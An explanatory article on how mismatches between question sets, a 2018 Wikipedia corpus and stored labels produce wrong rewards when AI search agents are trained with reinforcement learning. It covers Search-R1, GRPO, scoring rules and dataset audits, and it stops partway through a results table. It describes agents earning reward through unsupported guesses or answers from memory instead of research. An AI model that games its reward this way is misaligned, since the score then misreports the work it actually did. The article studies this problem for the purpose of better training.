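# How mismatched document collections corrupt rewards in the training of AI search agents

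## How search agents are trained on a fixed document collection

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by writing a search query, reading the passages that come back, and searching again if it needs to. The older technique of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) typically runs one search, with the question itself as the query, and gives the results to the model. A search agent can use what it finds in one search to write the next query.

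The standard way to train a search agent is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Training needs questions, a label for each question (the stored reference answer) and a corpus (the fixed, locally stored document collection that the agent searches). These usually come from different projects and years. Where they don't match, the score can be wrong, so an agent may get no reward after searching well or full marks after guessing. How much harm this does depends on the details of the training setup.

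### One rollout, from question to score

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models, mostly with 3 or 7 billion parameters, to search a local copy of Wikipedia. Later researchers have borrowed heavily from this setup. For example, *A²TGPO* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) used *Search-R1*'s retrieval environment more than a year later.

The prompt tells the model to reason first, to put any query between a pair of search markers, and to put its final answer between a pair of answer markers. It sets no other requirements. A controlling program monitors the model's output. When the closing search marker appears, the program pauses generation, runs the search, appends the top three passages to the text and resumes generation. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a line telling it to rethink. The attempt ends when the model answers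 or has used four actions. A rollout is one complete attempt, including its reasoning, searches, retrieved passages and final answer.

In one published rollout, the agent must find the city and state where the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious was born. The label is "McComb, Mississippi". The agent reasons that it must first identify the singer, and searches for "Curious fragrance information". The search returns the opening of Wikipedia's article on the perfume, which names Britney Spears. The agent then searches for "Britney Spears birthplace" and gets a passage that gives McComb, Mississippi. This settles the question, but the agent runs a third search, on McComb itself, before it answers "McComb, Mississippi". The rollout scores 1 because the answer matches the label.

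Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as the model checking its own work. They may be right, but the score does not depend on it. The model would also have scored 1 with only two searches, or with a lucky guess and no search. For comparison, Jin and colleagues show a model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine. Using only its parametric memory (what a model knows from earlier training), it identified the singer as Beyoncé, answered "Houston" and scored 0.

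An outcome reward is a single score for the whole rollout, based only on the final answer. Jin and colleagues used one, giving no marks for sensible queries, relevant passages or correct formatting. They also avoided using a second neural network as the judge, because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward and retraining a judge takes compute. Even with this crude reward, their 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.431 on seven question-answering sets, where 1 would mean every answer right, compared with 0.304 for one-shot RAG with the same retriever and corpus and 0.276 for reinforcement learning without search.

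The number of passages returned per search also affected the results. Three passages gave the best average, compared with 0.400 for five and 0.375 for one. Jin and colleagues suspect that a single passage too often misses the evidence, while five bring in irrelevant text and may teach the model not to rely on retrieved passages.

By the end of a rollout, much of the text comes from Wikipedia rather than the model. Training minimises a quantity called the loss, which is computed over tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes. Each update raises or lowers the probability of the tokens the loss covers. If these included the retrieved passages, a successful rollout would train the model to reproduce Wikipedia text and a failed one would train it not to, neither of which has anything to do with searching well. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved tokens,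 so that only the tokens the model wrote count in the loss. The model still reads the passages, and everything it writes afterwards depends on them. Without the mask, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 0.431 to 0.343, and the 3-billion-parameter model's from 0.303 to 0.262.

### Scoring the answer

Jin and colleagues score answers by exact match (EM). An answer scores 1 if it is identical to the label after normalisation, which usually means ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. If the label is "McComb, Mississippi", then "mccomb mississippi" scores 1 and "McComb" scores 0.

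Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words, and Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SearchGym*, use it as their training reward. Precision P is the share of the answer's words that occur in the label, recall R is the share of the label's words that occur in the answer, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

For the answer "McComb", P is 1 and R is 1/2, so F1 is 2/3.

| Answer (label: "McComb, Mississippi") | EM | Token F1 |
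|---|---|---|
| mccomb mississippi | 1 | 1.00 |
| McComb | 0 | 0.67 |
| Jackson, Mississippi | 0 | 0.50 |
| Houston | 0 | 0.00 |

Token F1 gives more credit to correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. It also gives more credit to some wrong answers, since naming the wrong city in the right state earns half credit. Both rules only compare two short strings, so what the agent retrieved doesn't affect the score.

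### The 2018 Wikipedia corpus and the questions paired with it

Wiki-18, the corpus in the Search-R1 setup, predates search agents of this kind. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) prepared it for *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* to test a retriever, the component that picks out passages for a query. Their retriever converts the query and every passage into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. Jin and colleagues kept the corpus but used E5, a newer retriever of the same general kind.

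Karpukhin and colleagues started from a complete downloadable copy of English Wikipedia dated 20 December 2018. They used existing software to extract the running text of each article, which removed tables, lists, disambiguation pages and infoboxes (the panels of basic facts beside many articles). Then they cut each article into separate blocks of 100 words and put the article's title in front of each block. This produced 21,015,324 passages.

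The cutting may have lost more text. According to *Dense Hierarchical Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2021), which prepared the same dump differently, the original procedure discarded blocks shorter than 100 words. If that is right, most articles lost their last few sentences, and articles of under 100 words produced no passages.

Four question sets matter most here, and each has its own relation to Wikipedia.

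Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, kept queries for which a Wikipedia page appeared among the top five search results. They showed annotators that page and asked them to mark a long answer, usually a paragraph, and within it a short answer, usually a name or other entity. Google distributes each question with a rendered copy of its page, so the evidence is included. Replacing that page with Wiki-18 can lose the evidence, because the preparation of Wiki-18 removed tables and lists. About 26% of the long answers are tables, lists or parts of them, and 73% are paragraphs. Some of the facts in the tables and lists also occur in running text, so the share of questions that lost their evidence this way is probably below 26%.

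Karpukhin and colleagues ran into this problem when training their retriever. They needed to find each question's original passage in the new corpus, and they discarded questions for which the match failed because of different Wikipedia versions or processing. This removed about a quarter of the Natural Questions training questions, leaving 58,880 of 79,168. A failed match does not prove that the answer is missing from the new corpus, since another passage may contain it.

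The other three sets contain multi-hop questions, which require facts from more than one document. The Curious question is multi-hop because one article leads to Spears and another to McComb.

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) used a Wikipedia dump of 1 October 2017, more than a year older than Wiki-18. Crowd workers read pairs of opening paragraphs, many from articles joined by a hyperlink, and wrote questions that required both. They also marked the sentences that support each answer, which later made it possible to check whether a corpus contains the evidence.

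2WikiMultihopQA is newer than Wiki-18. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) generated its questions from templates. They combined a Wikipedia dump from 1 January 2020 with a 31 December 2019 dump of Wikidata, a database of structured facts. When the dumps lacked a needed entity, they took it from the live sites. A question can therefore rely on an article created in 2019, which Wiki-18 does not contain.

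*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) uses paragraphs from more than one version of Wikipedia. It builds its questions by chaining together simpler ones from five earlier Wikipedia-based datasets, including Natural Questions. For example, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" joins a question about who the first president was to a question about who succeeded Sam Nujoma. Each simpler question comes with its own paragraph, taken from whatever version of Wikipedia the earlier dataset used.

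2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue began as reading-comprehension datasets. Each question came with 10 paragraphs in 2WikiMultihopQA and 20 in MuSiQue, and the model had to find the answer in them. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (2022) converted both datasets into search tasks by pooling all the paragraphs from each one into a separate corpus, which guarantees that each corpus contains every supporting paragraph for its questions.

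Most research on search agents has used one shared corpus for all questions. Jin and colleagues trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and held out 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue for testing, with Wiki-18 as the corpus throughout. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained on the three multi-hop sets, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, and found that Wiki-18 lacks many of the documents those questions need.

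### From score to update

A score of 0 or 1 says little until training turns it into a change in the model. Many groups do this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which judges each rollout against other rollouts for the same question. The model produces a group of G rollouts, and the scoring program gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of rollout i is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

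where μ is the average of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. The advantage is therefore how far a rollout's reward lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations.

Jin and colleagues used groups of five rollouts. If one of the five matches the label, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the successful rollout has an advantage of +2 and each of the others has −0.5. If four succeed, each success has an advantage of +0.5 and the failure has −2. A rollout with the rarer outcome therefore has an advantage of larger magnitude. If all five rewards are 0 or all five are 1, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to this part of the update.

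GRPO then applies the advantage to every token the agent wrote in that rollout. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely in the same context, and a negative one makes them less likely. In the Curious rollout, the useful first query, the unnecessary third query and the final answer would all receive the same advantage, because GRPO in this form doesn't measure how much each step contributed to the reward.

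To keep any single update from going too far, GRPO clips it. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the model as it now stands, divided by its probability under the model that produced the rollout. Each token contributes

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)$$

to the objective, which training maximises. Jin and colleagues set ε to 0.2. Once a token from a successful rollout has become 20% more probable than it was, a further increase gains nothing, and the same holds for a token from a failed rollout once its probability has fallen by 20%. The objective averages these contributions over the tokens the model wrote in each rollout, leaving out the retrieved ones, and then over the group. It also subtracts a small penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Clipping limits the size of a step. It does nothing about the direction, which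 comes entirely from the sign of the advantage and so from the reward.

GRPO takes its clipping from an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the remaining reward from each point in a rollout. A token's advantage depends on how the outcome compares with the critic's prediction at that point, so advantages can differ between tokens in the same rollout, and PPO doesn't need a group of rollouts for comparison.

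Jin and colleagues used PPO by default, including for the averages quoted above. GRPO learned faster in their experiments, but its reward collapsed in long runs. The final scores do not clearly favour either method. With the 7-billion-parameter base model, PPO averaged 0.431 and GRPO 0.350, but with the instruction-tuned version GRPO was slightly ahead, at 0.396 to 0.385. Both methods train the model on the same reward, which is calculated by comparing its answer with the label.

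### Why the corpus stays offline

An obvious way to avoid an outdated corpus is to let the agent search the live web during training. The main objection is the price. Zhang and colleagues estimate the cost of one pass through 30,000 questions, with 8 rollouts per question and an average of 3 searches per rollout:

$$30{,}000 \times 8 \times 3 = 720{,}000 \text{ search calls.}$$

At commercial rates, that comes to more than $500 per run. A well-funded laboratory can afford this once, but researchers rarely train only once. They vary the learning rate, the reward and the model, repeat failed runs, and often go through the questions several times (Zhang and colleagues trained for five passes), paying for every search. A local corpus costs nothing per query. It also returns the same passages for the same query a year later, so two groups can compare training methods without changes to the web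 affecting the results.

Training with live search does not clearly produce better agents either. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of an agent called ASearcher, one trained on a local corpus and the other on the live web. The local version averaged 56.6% on seven question-answering datasets, and the web version averaged 54.6%. On two harder research benchmarks, the web version was well ahead on one and the local version on the other.

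Researchers who train agents offline assume that the label is right and that the corpus can lead the agent to it. A score of 1 indicates successful research, and a score of 0 a failure, only if both assumptions hold. The people who built the question sets had already found exceptions to the first. Four experts judged 16% of a sample of short answers in Natural Questions to be wrong, and Ho and colleagues found that 8 of 100 sampled 2WikiMultihopQA questions rested on a Wikidata fact that did not match the Wikipedia article. The second assumption had even less support. Karpukhin and colleagues assembled Wiki-18 to test a retriever, before 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue existed.

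## How questions, documents and labels disagree, and which rewards come out wrong

A mismatch is any disagreement between question, corpus and label that makes the reward unreliable. The corpus may lack the evidence, the question may be undated or unclear, and the label may be outdated or wrong. One training question can have several of these faults at once.

Evidence is absent from the corpus when no passage or combination of passages in it supports the correct answer. The relevant article may be newer than the corpus, an editor may have removed the sentence, or the fact may have been in a table that was left out when Wiki-18 was prepared. Researchers knew of the risk years before anyone trained search agents this way. *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering* (2019) says that using one Wikipedia dump for several question sets is common practice,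 and warns that later edits can rephrase or remove a fact. Its experiments used separate dumps for HotpotQA and Natural Questions.

A label is outdated if it was true when recorded but no longer is. A question is undated if its answer changes over time and its wording does not specify a date. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) gives the example "Who made the most three point shots in the NBA?", to which the answer was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014. The two faults usually occur together, since "Ray Allen" would stay correct if the question included "as of 2014".

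How quickly an answer changes also matters. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) sorts questions into never-changing, slow-changing (the answer typically changes over several years, up to ten) and fast-changing (within a year or less). Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) add in *How often do Answers Change?* that the rate of change can depend on context. The labels in Natural Questions and the passages in Wiki-18 both date from around 2018. They will probably give the same outdated answer to a slow-changing question, but their answers to a fast-changing one may differ from each other as well as from the current answer.

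A question is unclear if it has more than one reasonable reading, or none. This may only become apparent once the agent starts researching. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?", which looks precise, but Wikipedia lists both a London premiere on 4 November 2001 and a cinema release on 16 November. If the label holds only one of these dates, an agent that reports the other gets no reward.

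Some labels were never correct. The training data for Search-R1 includes the question "what's the monkeys name in the lion king?" with the label "Kwaheri", but the monkey's name is Rafiki.

### Failed searches and failed string matches

Rewards can also be wrong when the question, corpus and label agree. The retriever may miss a document that is present, or the string match may reject a correct paraphrase. These faults need different repairs from mismatch. Adding documents to the corpus, for example, doesn't help a retriever find the ones already there.

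Figures from Karpukhin and colleagues give a rough idea of how often retrievers miss. Their retriever's top 20 passages included the answer for 78.4% of the Natural Questions test set, and its top 100 included it for 85.4%. So for about 7% of questions, Wiki-18 held a passage containing the answer, but a system that read only the top 20 would have missed it. Search-R1's agents get three passages per search, although they can search again with a better query.

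Zhang and Choi took 209 questions whose answers had changed since 2018 and checked whether the top 50 retrieved passages contained the answer as of February 2021. With Wikipedia from December 2018, the passages contained it for 35.4% of the questions, and some of those matches must be coincidences, since the text was older than the fact. Switching to Wikipedia from February 2021 raised the share to 60.3%, and training the retriever further on newer data raised it to 66.0%. For 267 questions whose answers had not changed, the share was 74.9% even with the old corpus. Most of the shortfall on the changed questions therefore came from the corpus, but part of it came from a retriever that had learned from older questions.

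Exact match rejects many correct answers. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,490 distinct answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from Natural Questions. Two of the researchers judged each answer with access to a search engine, and a third person settled disagreements. Accuracy was on average 24 percentage points higher under human judgment than under exact match. InstructGPT, prompted without examples, rose from 12.6% to 71.4%, largely because its long replies could not match the short labels. Agents trained on exact match probably stop writing such long replies quickly, so a better guide is the gain of 13 to 22 points for the ten systems built for this kind of question.

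More than half of the rejected answers meant the same as the label, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar" and "s-block" for "s block". Others differed from the label but were also correct. For example, a system asked for a former name of Beijing answered "Jicheng", while the label was "Peking". The fault there is in the question, which has several right answers.

According to *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), string matching often rejects answers that people accept, but it rarely accepts answers that people reject. This assumes that the label is correct, since an answer that matches a wrong label is also wrong.

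Token F1 reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *SimpleWikiSearch*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested several models on 300 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA. GPT-5.4 scored 67.9 on token F1, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored 82.3. When another language model judged whether each answer was factually equivalent to the label, the two scored almost the same, at 90.3% and 89.7%. Xiong and Zhang attribute the F1 gap to GPT-5.4's longer or paraphrased answers.

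### Three tests of an answer

An answer can be judged by whether it is true today, whether the corpus supports it, and whether it matches the label. The reward depends only on the label match. Whether the agent deserved the reward depends on the other two, which can conflict, so anyone who calls a reward wrong needs to state the standard of truth they are using.

Judged by the stated standard, a false negative reward occurs when a correct answer receives no reward, and a false positive reward occurs when an incorrect answer receives one. An unsupported match is an answer that matches the label even though nothing the agent retrieved supports it.

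The table below gives two verdicts on each answer, one based on whether it is true today and the other on whether the corpus supports it.

| True today? | Corpus supports it? | Matches label? | Reward | By today's facts | By the corpus | How it can happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | deserved | deserved | stable fact, sound label |
| yes | yes | no | 0 | **false negative** | **false negative** | wrong label, second reading or paraphrase |
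| yes | no | yes | 1, unsupported match | deserved | **false positive** | document missing, agent remembers the fact |
| yes | no | no | 0 | **false negative** | deserved | agent remembers something newer than the corpus |
| no | yes | yes | 1 | **false positive** | deserved | label and corpus outdated in the same way |
| no | yes | no | 0 | deserved | **false negative** | label and corpus from different dates |
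| no | no | yes | 1, unsupported match | **false positive** | **false positive** | agent guesses a wrong label |
| no | no | no | 0 | deserved | deserved | ordinary mistake |

Only two combinations give a wrong reward whether answers are judged by truth or by support in the corpus: a true, supported answer that fails to match the label, and a false, unsupported answer that matches it. In four others, whether the reward is wrong depends on which standard is used, because the corpus either lacks the current facts or contradicts them.

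Whether a match is unsupported does not depend on the standard of truth. The table marks the cases in which the corpus contains no supporting evidence. An agent can also produce an unsupported match when the corpus does contain the evidence, if it searches badly or not at all and then guesses the label, as could happen with the Curious question.

Unsupported matches are common enough to matter. In *KILT*, Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020) tied eleven datasets to one Wikipedia snapshot and tested systems with and without search. BART, a language model without search, matched the label on 21.8% of Natural Questions test questions and 15.4% of HotpotQA's, and all of those matches were unsupported. BART is tiny by current standards, and larger models memorize more facts. Zhao and colleagues found that search agents in training also often answered correctly even though Wiki-18 lacked the documents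 they needed.

Petroni and colleagues also devised a score that credits a matching answer only if the system ranks a complete set of evidence pages at the top of its results. By this score, a retrieval-augmented model fell from 44.4% to 32.7% on Natural Questions and from 27.0% to 3.2% on HotpotQA. The drop overstates how many matching answers were unsupported, because the model read five passages and the score counted only the top one or two pages. Other pages may have contained the same facts.

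The corpus standard is arguably the right one for training. A search agent should report what its sources support, and during training the corpus is its only source. The standard is harsh when the corpus doesn't address the question, because it then counts a true answer from memory as an error. Users eventually want today's facts, but an agent confined to 2018 documents can't discover them.

### SearchGym's audit of the Search-R1 training questions

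To explain why Search-R1's training became unstable, Zhang and colleagues checked its training questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA against roughly current facts. They used Qwen-2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, to look for four kinds of defect in the question–label pairs, and it flagged 20.64% of the pairs. Their solution was to build a synthetic corpus.

| Defect | Share of pairs | Example | Label |
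|---|---|---|---|
| Time-sensitive | 12.75% | "Rank of indian economy in terms of nominal gdp?" | seventh |
| Unclear | 4.71% | "when does 13 reasons why season 2 episode 1?" | May 18, 2018 |
| Factually wrong | 2.82% | "who was the 2nd longest serving chief minister in india?" | Indira Gandhi |
| Mixed-language | 0.36% | "De donde es el area 722 en usa?" | East central Florida |

The four shares add up to exactly 20.64%, so the audit counted each flagged pair under only one heading, though some of the examples could fit under two or three.

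Zhang and colleagues give "fourth" as the correct answer to the question about India's GDP. Suppose that Wiki-18 matches the label and ranks India seventh. An agent that answers "fourth" from memory scores 0, and an agent that searches and reports "seventh" scores 1. Both rewards are wrong by today's facts but right by the corpus. The agent learns to trust a retrieved passage over its memory, which is arguably what a search agent should learn.

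Suppose the ranking changed between the date of the label and the date of the corpus, so that Wiki-18 has "sixth" where the label has "seventh". Only an agent that answers "seventh" is rewarded, so one that searches well and reports "sixth" scores 0. By the corpus standard that score is a false negative, and better searching would not fix it.

Zhang and colleagues argue that questions like this turn retrieval into guesswork, because the agent cannot tell which year's figure the label uses. This is true if the corpus gives figures for several years, or for a different year from the label, but not if it gives one current figure that matches the label. The audit cannot distinguish these cases, because the judge had only the question and the label and did not search Wiki-18.

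The other time-sensitive example is "How many times has uga been sec championship?" UGA is the University of Georgia, and the SEC is the Southeastern Conference, an American college sports league. The label is 13 and the correction is 16. If the question is about football titles, 13 was correct from December 2017 until December 2022, which includes the date of Wiki-18. So the label was probably right for the corpus, provided that the corpus kept the number in its running text. But the question doesn't name a sport, and "been sec championship" could mean playing in the championship game rather than winning it. An agent that counted appearances would fail because of this ambiguity, whatever the date of its documents.

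The "chief minister" example is the most complicated. The label is Indira Gandhi, who was prime minister of India, but a chief minister heads the government of an Indian state. The label is therefore wrong for the question as written, and an agent scores 0 for finding the right chief minister and 1 for confusing the two offices. However, the person who typed the query may well have meant "prime minister", in which case the label is sensible and the mistake is in the question.

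An agent that researched the question properly in Wiki-18 could not have arrived at Naveen Patnaik, Zhang and colleagues' correction. Patnaik took office in March 2000 and had served less than 19 years by December 2018, whereas Jyoti Basu of West Bengal had served 23. The agent's answer would have earned no reward under either the label or the correction. The audit lists this question under factual errors, although its answer also changes over time.

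### How much weight the audit can bear

Time-sensitive pairs make up 62% of everything the judge flagged, so the audit's headline figure depends heavily on whether 2018 labels agree with a 2018 corpus. They probably often do, but there is at least one documented exception. *Natural Questions* includes "what nfl team does robert griffin iii play for", with the label "currently a free agent". *Lost in the Middle* (2023) notes that the late-2018 Wikipedia lists Griffin as playing for the Baltimore Ravens, so an agent that reported the Ravens would score 0. The paper describes the mismatch between this corpus and the Natural Questions labels as small but gives no count. Nobody appears to have measured how many of the 12.75% have a label that the corpus contradicts, as in the Griffin question, and how many have one that it confirms.

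Replacing Wiki-18 with a current Wikipedia would make the rewards for many of these questions worse. Xiong and Zhang built their search environment from a June 2026 dump and tested agents in it on several older question sets, including HotpotQA. When an undated question has an outdated label, an agent in such an environment finds the current answer, reports it correctly, and scores 0. That score is wrong according to both the corpus and today's facts, whereas the reward for the answer retrieved from the 2018 corpus was wrong only according to today's facts.

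The judge, Qwen-2.5-72B, may also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues report no error rate for it, and they explain the time-sensitive flags partly by conflict with the model's internal knowledge, which has its own cut-off date and mistakes. Kamalloo and colleagues found that such judges can accept wrong answers. People marked 47 of InstructGPT's answers to their 301 questions as incorrect and unsupported by any source. InstructGPT, acting as the judge, accepted 30 of the 47, and GPT-4 accepted 9. These rates don't carry over to Qwen-2.5-72B, which is a later model with a different task, but they are a reason to want people to check a sample of its judgments.

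Even modest errors would change the result a good deal. Let s be the share of defective pairs that the judge flags and f the share of sound pairs that it flags by mistake. If p is the true share of defective pairs, then

$$0.2064 = p\,s + (1-p)\,f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{0.2064 - f}{s - f}.$$

If the judge catches 80% of the defects and wrongly flags 10% of the sound pairs, p is about 15%. If it catches only half of the defects and wrongly flags 5% of the sound pairs, p is about 35%. These error rates are invented for illustration, but they are plausible.

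Some flagged pairs would also do no harm in training. The judge flagged "when does 13 reasons why season 2 episode 1?" because it lacks a verb, but most readers will understand it, and the label answers it. Another flagged question asks in garbled English which country won the 2017 Confederations Cup, and its label, "Germany", is correct. Mixed language can do harm when the label is a phrase such as "East central Florida", because a correct answer in Spanish would fail the string match. The label in the audit's other mixed-language example is a person's name, which is the same in both languages.

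### What other researchers measured

Manual annotation of Natural Questions broadly supports the audit's figure for time-sensitivity. Zhang and Choi asked three annotators whether the answer to each question depends on when someone asks it, and counted a question as time-dependent if at least two said it does. They put the share in Natural Questions at around 15%. The audit's figure of 12.75% is close, but not strictly comparable because it also covers HotpotQA.

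Zhang and Choi's breakdown shows a pattern that the audit missed. Annotators called 41.6% of questions time-dependent when the evidence for the answer was in a table, compared with 11.1% when it was in ordinary paragraphs. Sports records, rankings and episode counts tend to be in tables, and tables were removed when Wiki-18 was prepared. The questions most likely to have an outdated label are therefore also among the most likely to have lost their evidence.

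Answers also change quickly enough that a label and a corpus dated only months apart can disagree. Zhang and Choi measured how long the previous answer to each time-dependent question had stayed true. The durations varied widely, but a large proportion were around one year.

The audit flagged 4.71% of questions as unclear, far fewer than the human studies did. Min and colleagues had workers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each of 14,042 questions from Natural Questions. The workers found more than one answer for 51% of the development questions, 56% of the test questions and 47% of the training questions. The training figure is probably lower because only one worker looked at each training question.

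Most of this gap probably arises because Min and colleagues' workers read the articles and the audit's judge did not. "What season does meredith and derek get married in grey's anatomy?" seems clear to someone who doesn't know that the couple married informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. In a sample of 100 items, Min and colleagues traced the ambiguity to an unclear event of this kind in 39%, to an unclear person or thing, such as two football players called Clay Matthews, in 23%, and to time in 13%. Zhang and Choi think the last figure understates how many questions depend on time, because people don't regard a question as ambiguous when it has only one answer at the moment.

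This kind of ambiguity is a particular problem for training search agents. A model that answers from memory will tend to give the best-known answer, which is often the label. An agent that reads further may find and report the second answer, and lose the reward because it was thorough. It is hard to say how often this happens, because half of the questions are ambiguous but many of those have one dominant reading that both the label and the agent will follow.

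People also disagree about the right answers. Min and colleagues report that pairs of annotators gave the same answer string on only 49.2% of the Natural Questions test set, largely because of ambiguous questions. In a study by Kamalloo and colleagues, two judges disagreed about 13.6% of answers even with a search engine. Most of the disputed questions were ambiguous ("what is the corporate tax rate in great britain"), asked for a list ("who dies in the lost city of z") or depended on the date ("latest series of keeping up with the kardashians").

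The audit's 2.82% for factual errors looks low beside the 16% that experts found in a sample of short answers from Natural Questions. HotpotQA may have cleaner labels, which would pull the average down. A judge with no documents also probably misses errors outside its own knowledge. Zhang and Choi found further signs of unreliable labels when they compared their own answers for 2018 with the originals. Of the 50 disagreements they examined, they attributed 18% to inconsistent annotation in Natural Questions and 12% to their own annotators. The other 70% came from ambiguous questions or from the same answer in a different form.

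None of the audit's categories covers missing evidence, which can only be detected by searching the corpus. Karpukhin and colleagues could not match a quarter of the Natural Questions training questions to Wiki-18. The removal of tables and lists and changes to Wikipedia itself are more likely explanations than the cutting of articles into 100-word blocks. *Dense Hierarchical Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* also removed tables and lists but cut the same dump along section boundaries, and it kept 59,906 of the 79,168 questions, only 1,026 more than Karpukhin and colleagues.

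Petroni and colleagues had similar losses with a different snapshot, from 1 August 2019. For each question, they located the original page, following redirects if its title had changed, and searched it for the span most similar to the original evidence. They measured similarity with BLEU, which scores overlapping word sequences from 0 to 1, and dropped development and test questions if any piece of evidence scored below 0.5. This removed 16.1% of the development questions in Natural Questions and 22.8% of those in HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions were more likely to be dropped because each needs evidence from two pages and the dataset's dump was 22 months older than the snapshot.

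A low BLEU score can mean that an editor reworded a sentence but kept the fact, so these percentages count some surviving evidence as lost. They also miss some losses. After people checked the remaining Natural Questions items against the snapshot, Petroni and colleagues discarded another 258 development questions, about 8% of those left. The two steps together removed 23% of the development set.

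## A controlled test: evidence missing from the 2018 Wikipedia corpus

Zhao and colleagues measured how much evidence Wiki-18 lacks, then trained the same agents with and without the missing evidence. They could do this because HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue identify the documents that support each answer. Wiki-18 lacks 295,331 of those documents. As a result, 3,321 of the 9,000 questions in a training set (37%) had no retrievable evidence.

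The count is based on documents, so it may include some questions that Wiki-18 can still answer. If a duke's biography is missing, an article about his son may still give the duke's date of death. A multi-hop question can also be missing only one of its documents, which leaves the agent less to guess.

### Why these questions are not harmless

Search-R1 answered 1,697 of these 3,321 questions correctly in at least one rollout, and 831 of those in every rollout. If it had failed all the questions in every rollout, they would have done little except waste computing time, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose rewards are all equal.

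| Result across a question's rollouts | Questions | Share of the 3,321 |
|---|---|---|
| Never correct | 1,624 | 49% |
| Sometimes correct | 866 | 26% |
| Always correct | 831 | 25% |

The 866 questions with mixed results drive updates even though the corpus lacked their annotated evidence. Even if all 5,679 answerable questions also had mixed results, these 866 would make up 13% of the groups that drive updates. The true share is probably higher, since agents always pass or always fail some answerable questions too.

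Zhao and colleagues attribute the successes to parametric memory. Lucky guesses probably contribute too, because many questions have only two possible answers. Ho and colleagues report that 31.2% of the answers in 2WikiMultihopQA are "yes" or "no". About half of its questions are comparisons, such as "Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?" HotpotQA also includes yes/no comparisons.

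Zhao and colleagues used eight rollouts per question. An agent that chose at random between two answers would produce a mixed group 99.2% of the time and get all eight right only once in 256 questions. Real models don't guess at random and may lean towards the same answer every time, but questions with two plausible answers are still a likely source of mixed groups. For most of the 831 questions that Search-R1 always got right, it probably relied on something more reliable than guessing, such as a remembered fact or evidence elsewhere in the corpus.

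### Wiki-fixed and the four training methods

Wiki-fixed repairs Wiki-18 by adding the missing documents. It is only about 1.4% larger than the original, which has 21 million passages. Zhao and colleagues' dataset card, *wiki fixed*, lists 295,311 additions, 20 fewer than the paper reports.

An agent searching Wiki-fixed must still find the right passage among millions of unrelated ones, unlike an agent searching the small, separate corpora that earlier researchers built for each question set. The published index uses a large, recent retriever, Qwen3-8B-Embedding, instead of the E5 model in Jin and colleagues' setup.

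Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on each corpus using four methods that differ in how they divide credit among the steps of a rollout. They tested all eight agents on both corpora. Each agent could use up to four search turns.

In this comparison, Search-R1 refers to training with GRPO rather than PPO, using an outcome reward. A correct and properly formatted answer earns 1, a correct answer with too many answer markers earns 0.25, and anything else earns 0.

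GiGPO adds a second advantage for individual steps. It compares what several rollouts did next when they were in nearly the same situation. Steps closer to the end of a rollout receive more of the final reward, which encourages shorter rollouts.

IGPO rewards every turn that makes the label more probable. If π is the probability that the model assigns to the label given everything in the rollout so far, the reward for turn t is

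$$r_t = \log \pi(\text{label} \mid \text{rollout up to turn } t) - \log \pi(\text{label} \mid \text{rollout up to turn } t-1).$$

At the final turn, IGPO instead uses token F1 as the reward, with a fixed penalty for bad formatting. A question whose evidence is missing from the corpus can still affect IGPO training when every final answer is wrong, because each search raises or lowers the probability the model assigns to the label.

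Tree-GRPO starts new rollouts from intermediate points of existing ones, so it can compare branches that share a beginning and differ only in what follows.

### Training and testing on each corpus

The table gives average exact match, in percent, over five question sets. Three were used for training. The other two are PopQA, which has single-hop questions, and Bamboogle, which has 125 multi-hop questions and little weight in the average.

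| Method | Trained on Wiki-18, tested on Wiki-18 | Trained on Wiki-fixed, tested on Wiki-18 | Trained on Wiki-18, tested on Wiki-fixed | Trained on Wiki-fixed, tested on Wiki-fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 36.15 | 39.89 | 43.69 | 49.49 |
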